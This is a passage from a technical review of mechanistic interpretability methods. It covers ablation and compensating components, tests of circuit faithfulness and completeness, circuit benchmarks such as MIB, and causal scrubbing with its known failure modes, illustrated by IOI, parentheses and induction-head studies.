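$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core neurons in the ordinary run and opposes them less as their signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

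This is good evidence against backups that switch on suddenly, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence of how common counterweights are, since the researchers chose the 81 units because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of causes may well differ between tasks. Their account helps explain why the choice of replacement value matters so much, because zeros and averages correspond to different doses, and those doses vary from prompt to prompt.

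Cancellation is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, many layers partly undid what the previous layer had written. The typical cosine similarity between neighbours' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exact opposition and 0 means no relation. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, some computation helps produce the answer even though the next layer removes its results.

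This makes "serving the task" harder to define. A counterweight lowers the right answer's logit in every normal run. Removing it would improve a score based on correct answers, but a circuit needs it to match the full model. Leaving out such units is one way to get a score like 150 percent when measuring that match.

### Needed for one task, or for every task

A component can pass a well-run ablation test and have no special connection to the task. Li and Subramani made this point by comparing circuits across six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a short passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

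For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate of what ablating it would do, and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

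They then zeroed the task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large part of a network does some harm, so they also zeroed a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the extra harm from losing the circuit, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

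The last measure compares circuits across tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 80 points, and removing any one of the other five lowers it by 79 points on average. The addition circuit is necessary, but its specificity gap is only 1 point.

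The real results for heads and MLP blocks were much like this:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap under mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

The last row is reassuring given Miller and colleagues' findings, because replacing zeros with averages changed the numbers somewhat but not the contrast between the two columns.

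The necessity figures for heads and blocks deserve more caution. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average example's circuit for addition includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none are left for a matched control. The control for such a circuit must be milder than intended, which probably makes necessity come out too high. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

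Boolean logic and addition were exceptions. Removing the Boolean logic circuit did little more harm than removing the control, perhaps partly because some of the models were not far above chance before the removal. Only addition had clearly specialised heads and blocks. Removing just the components that were in its circuit and not in another task's cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by an average of 25 percent on the other tasks.

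The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the work with another method, RelP, and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either one. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. RelP still gave the same broad contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points, so the conclusion about specificity is more reliable than any particular list of components.

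"This component serves addition" can therefore mean that addition fails without the component, or that addition depends on it more than other tasks do. The first is true of many MLP blocks, but those blocks are just as necessary for answering science questions. The second is often true of neurons, but the neurons that recur across a task's examples make up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit. The other 96 percent end up in the task's remainder, even though they scored highly on that example. Much of the remainder at this level may therefore be specific to certain inputs, and is probably neither idle nor a side process.

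Li and Subramani tested learned features, which aim to separate what superposition mixes together, only in Gemma-2-2B. Feature circuits there were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and about equally specific, but only slightly more consistent. None of the tasks involved longer answers or several steps of reasoning, and larger models might behave differently.

### When the score does not change

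*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleadingly small effect. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output in IOI. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

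They also prove that some backups are undetectable in the intact model. In their construction, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one has no effect. Any score computed from these quantities is therefore equal for the two. The difference appears only after someone removes the component that the backup stands in for.

Their method uses this by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model alone. But users must know which heads to remove first. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell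 to 40 percent, which is below chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 487,344 possible sets of three, and the number grows very quickly with larger models and larger sets. Completeness tests check whether a circuit includes all its backups.

Removing a component can also leave the score unchanged because the score doesn't measure what the component does. Li and Subramani found 256 features in Gemma-2-2B that recur across IOI examples. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent, while ablating each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, and that the features that pick out the name vary from one example to the next.

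If ablating a component doesn't change the score, the model didn't need that component to get that score on those prompts, with that replacement value and the rest of the network in place. This doesn't show that the component was doing nothing. Mean ablation doesn't even show that the score would stay the same without the component's output. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt in the task, its mean output is that vector, so the ablated run is identical to the normal one.

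## Testing a circuit for sufficiency and completeness

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three criteria for testing a circuit, and the IOI circuit's score of 87 percent reflects only one of them. Much later work builds on all three.

The circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, which work in three steps. On "Ann and Tom found a mango, and Tom gave it to", some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it turns attention away from "Tom". The name mover heads then attend to "Ann" and copy it to the output. Each head matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. That figure leaves out the MLP blocks, which stay on in every test. The model can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are ablated, so the task depends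 on more of the network than the figure includes.

### Three criteria and their formulas

Let $F(X)$ be the average lead of the right name's logit over the wrong one's when only the components in $X$ are working. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. The circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

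is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same parts from both should do the same damage to both. Finally, the circuit is minimal if every component $v$ in it has some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. A backup can satisfy this, because it only has to matter once the component it stands in for is gone.

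In the made-up ten-unit network, where the correct output is 10, a circuit of the two task units is faithful but incomplete. If $K$ is one task unit, removing it lowers the circuit's output to 5, while the full network's output stays at 10 because a backup takes over. Adding both backups makes the circuit complete, and it is also minimal. This four-unit circuit passes all three tests perfectly, but the tests don't detect the three side units outside it.

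For the IOI circuit, $F(M)$ is 3.56 and $F(C)$ is 0.46 lower, which gives the figure of 87 percent. Each component changed the score by at least 1 percent of $F(M)$ for some choice of $K$, which is a low threshold.

### Why researchers can only sample completeness

A completeness test has to cover every subset of the circuit's heads because a backup may start working only when a particular combination of them is missing. Removing the whole circuit at once would miss a backup that reads from the circuit's early heads, since the backup would fail along with them and the circuit would look complete. But 26 heads have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and the number doubles with every extra head. Testing each subset requires averaging over many prompts.

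Wang and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of subset. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes of heads with the same role, such as all the name movers. In both cases the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. Lastly, they built up $K$ one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the mismatch most. This search found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's score. The resulting sets combined heads from different classes and were mostly hard to interpret. Small mismatches on a sample of subsets don't show that a circuit is complete, since one large mismatch on an untested subset would show that it isn't.

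A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that write against the right name, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1. This is no worse than the full circuit's gap, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the circuit that includes the backups. Random removals and removals by class showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large mismatches in both circuits.

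A large mismatch doesn't always mean that something is missing from the circuit. Niels and Iván point out that when $K$ is empty, the completeness formula becomes the faithfulness formula, so an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete. In their example, a circuit with one working unit and one half of a cancelling pair fails the completeness test, and deleting the half of the pair makes it pass.

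### OR gates and missing backups

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to redundant inputs and uses logic gates to describe how a component's inputs combine. For a component with two inputs, an AND gate requires both, an OR gate requires either one, and an ADDER gate receives a separate contribution from each. A faithful circuit needs only one input of each OR gate, so a search that favours small circuits will drop the others.

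A search can find an input when testing in one direction and miss it in the other. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one input with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one input to its normal value.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output breaks | No recovery, because the other input is still wrong |
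| OR | No change, because the other input is enough | The output recovers |
| ADDER | The output partly breaks | The output partly recovers |

Most searches use only noising, so they find AND and ADDER gates but miss some or all of the inputs to OR gates. Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising tests and look for a circuit that does well on the two together. They can also sort connections by which test finds them. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, some of its ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

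They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search methods. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary one of equal size, and repeated searches gave more similar results. In IOI, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups. Faithfulness did not improve, so that score alone would not show the benefit. Their measure of completeness is narrower than Wang and colleagues' because it covers only the removal of the whole circuit.

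Denoising suits redundant inputs that are all active in a normal run. A backup head that is inactive until another head fails has no useful normal value to restore, so denoising would probably miss it too. Gong and colleagues can find such heads by removing the main ones first. When they added the heads they found to the IOI circuit, their measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, which leaves about half of the mismatch unexplained.

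Another check is to delete the circuit from the network and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports doing this in four models, for circuits that handle the concept of animacy. The circuits found by the second search had faithfulness close to zero. This is decent evidence against a compact backup that can stand in for the intact model, but according to the study, the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

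### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87 percent is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from compiled programs, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

Shi and colleagues' equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the prompts, and they accepted anything from 40 to 60 percent. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still depend statistically on the intact model's. If they do, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.

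The minimality test estimates how much difference an irrelevant connection makes by adding random paths to the circuit, removing one of the new connections and recording the change. Removing a real connection should cause a larger change than at least 90 percent of these removals.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
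| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are both from GPT-2 small, while the other discovered circuits come from toy transformers. Removing about 20 percent of the connections in the IOI circuit, or half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, had little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections, so they clearly capture something about the task.

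Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. It means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

They also found a problem with judging circuits by how much damage removing them does. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, ablating the entire model harmed performance on IOI less than ablating only the circuit. The same happened with the circuit for choosing a later year, but neither result appeared when the replacement values were zeros. Chen and colleagues' completeness measure relies on this kind of damage, so it may have the same problem.

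### Several circuits for one behaviour, several mechanisms in one circuit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested every possible circuit in the small network, which has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). It found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, it found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

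Some of the 85 are presumably smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added, but choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow them to one in these experiments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models might therefore be less ambiguous than toy networks, since they use the same weights for many tasks. Still, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

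A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5 percent of the model's connections. In the table, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model.

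| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's scores look as good as those of the specialised circuits and give no sign that it contains two mechanisms. But only 28 percent of its connections appear in both specialised circuits, while 15 percent appear only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the boxes circuit.

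A circuit that works on one variant of a task can also fail on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit they found on prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

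To address this, they drop the assumption that each task has one mechanism. They estimate how much each connection contributes on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and search for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other groups. The size of a task's circuit may therefore overstate the share of computation that any single prompt needs. For example, part of the addition-and-boxes circuit is probably idle on every addition prompt.

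### When a circuit outperforms the model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn a labelling scheme from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new, unlabelled sentence. The score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label, which keeps the model from just repeating it.

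The model has 1,152 heads. To test their circuit, Gao and Gao kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final token. The late MLP blocks and all earlier positions ran as normal, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation. The table shows the margins when the replacement values came from other prompts with the same pair of labels.

| Heads kept at the final token | Labels such as foo and bar | Labels such as zorp and quil |
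|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 at random | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 in the expanded circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 at random | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60 percent of the margin. The figures in the table are 49 percent for one kind of label and 59 percent for the other, or 60 and 77 percent when averages are used as the replacement values. The random sets did far worse, so the named heads do matter.

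The choice of replacement value could completely change the result. When the replacement values were averages from ordinary text, an earlier circuit of 67 heads had a negative margin, as did a random set of heads and a run with no heads. These averages were so different from the heads' usual output on the test prompts that the test could no longer distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

A subtler mistake made the circuit look better than it was. Gao and Gao first took replacement values from the next prompt in their file, which often had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the values contained helpful information about the answer. On labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49. With properly matched prompts, it scored 0.28 below the intact model.

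The 189-head circuit more than doubles the intact model's margin because the ablation removes heads in the later layers that, on balance, push the output away from the right answer. The IOI circuit could score 150 percent for the same reason. Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there doesn't reduce the margin. The circuit would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test even with $K$ empty, since its margin exceeds the model's by more than the model's own margin.

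A score above 100 percent therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete, and even a circuit that scores exactly 100 percent can omit important heads. Suppose that helpful heads add 14 to a margin and opposing heads subtract 4, so the full model's margin is 10. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones scores 140 percent. If the researcher then removes helpful heads that add 4, the score falls to 100 percent, although the circuit now lacks important heads of both kinds.

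The size of this circuit also depends on where the researchers stop adding heads. No single reader accounts for more than 0.09 of the margin, but removing twenty of them together lowers it by 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and many more contribute. The figure of "16 percent of heads" therefore comes from a cutoff in a long list of small effects, with no sharp boundary between the circuit and the remainder.

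### Replacing one fraction with a curve

*MIB* avoids choosing a cutoff by testing circuits of many sizes. For each search method, it takes circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the model's connections, using the weighted count described earlier. It then measures the faithfulness of each:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Rai and colleagues use the same formula. Plotting $f$ against $k$, the fraction of connections in the circuit, gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises with two areas:

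$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the model's behaviour. A circuit with $f = 1.5$ adds more to CPR than a perfect match ($f = 1$) would, but it counts against CMD as much as one with $f = 0.5$. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce a behaviour. CMD is better for judging how much of the computation a circuit covers, because it penalises leaving out components that reduce task performance.

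Very small circuits have little effect on either area. Both integrals weight all values of $k$ equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the range. Two methods could have similar scores even if one needs 1 percent of the connections to match the model and the other needs 5 percent, though the curve itself would show the difference.

Scores are also hard to judge because nobody knows the best possible curve for a real language model. The benchmark therefore includes a model trained to do IOI with a known circuit, where researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the right connections above the wrong ones.

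## Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

The circuit tests of Wang and colleagues check which components a task needs, but not what they compute. Causal scrubbing tests both. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research described the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head's output represents only whether a number is above 3. If that is right, replacing the output with its value on another input where the number is also above 3 should make no difference. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows and measures how much the loss rises.

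### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts: the network, drawn as a graph of computations; a simpler graph, called the interpretation, in which each node computes some feature of the input; and a map that assigns each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, any part of the network without a counterpart in the interpretation is unimportant.

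Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post on the method, uses the example of a small network that receives three numbers and has to answer whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Units A, B and C feed into unit D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

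The algorithm picks a reference input and works backwards from the output. At each important node, it draws a new random input that agrees with the previous one on that node's feature. For unimportant nodes, it draws any input at all. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference, one run might go like this:

| Unit | What the new input has to match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer for (5, 6, 7), which is yes | (2, 9, 1) |
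| A | Whether the first number in (2, 9, 1) is above 3, which it isn't | (1, 0, 8) |
| B | Whether the second number in (2, 9, 1) is above 3, which it is | (0, 7, 2) |
| C | Nothing | (6, 1, 5) |

The same rule applies to the inputs of A and B. A depends only on the first number, so it keeps the 1 from its input and gets its other two numbers from another random input, for example (1, 8, 3). B keeps its 7 and might get (9, 7, 0). The algorithm computes A, B and C on these inputs, passes the results to D, and compares D's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs yes, although no part of the network has processed (5, 6, 7). Averaging over many such runs gives the scrubbed loss.

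Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong because A checks both of the first two numbers and D ignores B. The intact network never makes a mistake, but scrubbing gives A a random second number, so when the correct answer is no, A may receive (3, 8, 1) and output yes. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the scrubbed network gets 19.2 percent of its answers wrong.

### The formula for loss recovered

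To put scrubbed losses on a common scale, the researchers compare them with two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which makes them unrelated to the network's outputs. In the example, 84 percent of the correct answers are yes, and shuffling gives an error rate of 26.9 percent. Using the error rate as the loss, the wrong hypothesis recovers 1 − 19.2/26.9, or 29 percent. A program that always answered yes would have an error rate of only 16 percent and would recover 40 percent.

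None of these figures is a share of the network's computation, since the formula doesn't count components or operations. The score can be negative or exceed 100 percent, and the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction". A hypothesis can also score 100 percent without explaining anything. If it treats the whole network as a single node that outputs the right answer, the only permitted swaps are between inputs with the same answer, and these leave the network's average loss unchanged. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to describe how specific the hypothesis is. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps and usually score lower.

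### Balanced parentheses

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer. The transformer classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and every parenthesis has a partner. Earlier work had suggested that two heads check the counts (the "count heads" below) and another checks the nesting (the "nesting head").

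They began with a general hypothesis and made it more accurate or more specific in steps:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the counts and one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
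| As the 93% hypothesis, with the nesting head checking each position separately | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a more accurate account of what it checks | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Details for both kinds of head | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The final hypothesis covers the most steps from input to output, and testing it combines up to 51 different inputs in one run. It recovers 72 percent of the loss, which is less than a program that ignores its input would recover. Only 26 percent of the strings are balanced, and a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would score 87 percent. Its loss would be 0.573, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22.

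One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment, which gives the final score as 80 percent in one place and 72 percent in another. The correct figure is 72 percent, because the formula gives 1 − (1.22 − 0.0003)/4.30 ≈ 0.72.

A constant guess scores so well because the zero point is very low. The network is extremely confident, so after shuffling, each wrong answer has an average loss of about 11. The researchers respond that the scrubbed network keeps this confidence, so each of its mistakes also adds a lot of loss. They expected that adjusting its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess, though they didn't report trying this. The accuracy figures partly support them, since the scrubbed network is right 82 percent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time. The hypothesis clearly captures part of what the network does, but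 the 72 percent figure greatly overstates how much.

Differences between scores are hard to interpret too. According to the hypothesis, the count heads depend on a particular head in the first layer. Replacing that head's output with a completely random value still recovered 84 percent of the loss, compared with 88 percent when the replacement came from a string with the same result on the count test. So a mistake about a central component would have lowered the score by only 4 points. Chan and colleagues note that they could not tell from the 88 percent score that their initial hypothesis had the wrong feature. They found the improvement to 93 percent because they already suspected that the count heads attend to the opening parenthesis.

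### Induction heads

The other original study concerns induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Marie", an induction head attends to "Curie" and raises its score as the next token. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records the previous token at each position. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed "Marie" last time.

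*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. An attention head has three kinds of input. Queries and keys determine where it attends, and values determine what it copies from there. According to the standard account, the queries and values come straight from the tokens themselves, and the keys come only from the head that records the previous token. The researchers scrubbed everything else, at first for one kind of input at a time and then for all three together:

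| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens matter, not just one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without any scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads follow a simple rule instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
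| Another rule covers cases where the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account did badly, and its parts scored higher when tested separately than together. The highest-scoring hypothesis leaves four heads unexplained, so it isn't the most informative. The researchers replaced three of these heads with a rule, which lowered the score by 5 points. The rule was that the heads attend to copies of the current token, so treating them as if they attended only to the current token should give nearly the same output. The final rule regained 3 points.

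These percentages can't be compared with those for parentheses, because zero is defined differently. Here, zero is the loss when the induction heads run on unrelated text and the rest of the model works normally. That loss is 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model, so the whole scale spans only 0.053. If zero were instead the loss with shuffled answers, even the model without working induction heads would presumably score well above zero, and the standard account's 35 percent would probably be much higher.

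### Wrong hypotheses that pass

In simple cases, the method ranks hypotheses sensibly. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests it on hand-built programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, and the loss grew as the hypotheses got more steps wrong.

The same post describes a wrong hypothesis that recovers 100 percent of the loss. A program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The hypothesis is that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0, and in the other quarter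 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the problem is visible only when each list is checked separately. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the intact model performs poorly, because then a swap can improve some of its answers.

A hypothesis can also leak the right answer into the scrubbed model and inflate its score. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a game in which a model is asked to guess an unpredictable bit. On easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't predict the bit should guess on easy rounds and decline on hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose we hypothesize, falsely, that the model can predict the bit on hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces each hard round with another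 round on which, under the hypothesis, the model gives the same answer. Half of these replacements are easy rounds on which the model happened to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model answers correctly on half of the hard rounds and declines on the rest. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the real model's.

In the parentheses study, splitting the nesting head's input at each position into several parts, each from a different string, raised the score from 77 to 84 percent. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should normally lower the score. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing the parts had diluted misleading signals that a single string would have carried intact. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can similarly inflate a score, as it does for circuits that outperform their models.

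Causal scrubbing also can't show which of two features the network uses if they always occur together in the dataset, because swapping inputs that agree on one leaves the other unchanged. And it tests each node of the interpretation only by its inputs and outputs. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the score doesn't depend on which sorting algorithm the network uses. One of the method's developers replied under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that an interpretation that divides the algorithm into separate steps would be tested on those steps.

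The developer's more general reply was that false hypotheses can make true predictions. Causal scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of a hypothesis, and failing the test is clearer evidence against the hypothesis than passing is for it. Redwood Research had acknowledged from the start that wrong hypotheses could pass, and proposed an adversarial check in which a critic may add any detail to the hypothesis. The added detail rules out some of the swaps, and if the score then changes a lot, the original hypothesis had left out something important. This check would catch the known examples, but the researchers hadn't worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. They also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

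### Later use

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publication, partly because the scores were so low. One of the developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. The other is interchange interventions, which also swap activations between inputs to test what the activations represent. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to averages in ablation.

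Full applications of causal scrubbing seem to be rarer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with nearly all weights set to zero, so that circuits are small enough to read. They tested the circuits mainly by mean ablation and by manually swapping activations to check what individual components represent. One circuit, which closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four components and the rest of the network. A mean-ablation test of this circuit doesn't show what the other 32 connections do.

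*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies a simpler version of causal scrubbing to networks that decode speech from brain activity. It keeps a small region of a layer's activity, such as 16 channels or a quarter of the time steps, from a chosen recording and replaces the rest with activity from a random one. This tests whether the region is enough to transfer information between spoken, mimed and imagined speech. The method doesn't use an interpretation graph that specifies what each part computes.

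### What happens to a side process

In the three-number example, suppose unit C computes whether the third number is prime, and D never uses the result. The correct hypothesis about the task leaves C out, so scrubbing gives C a random input. The network's answers don't change, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss.

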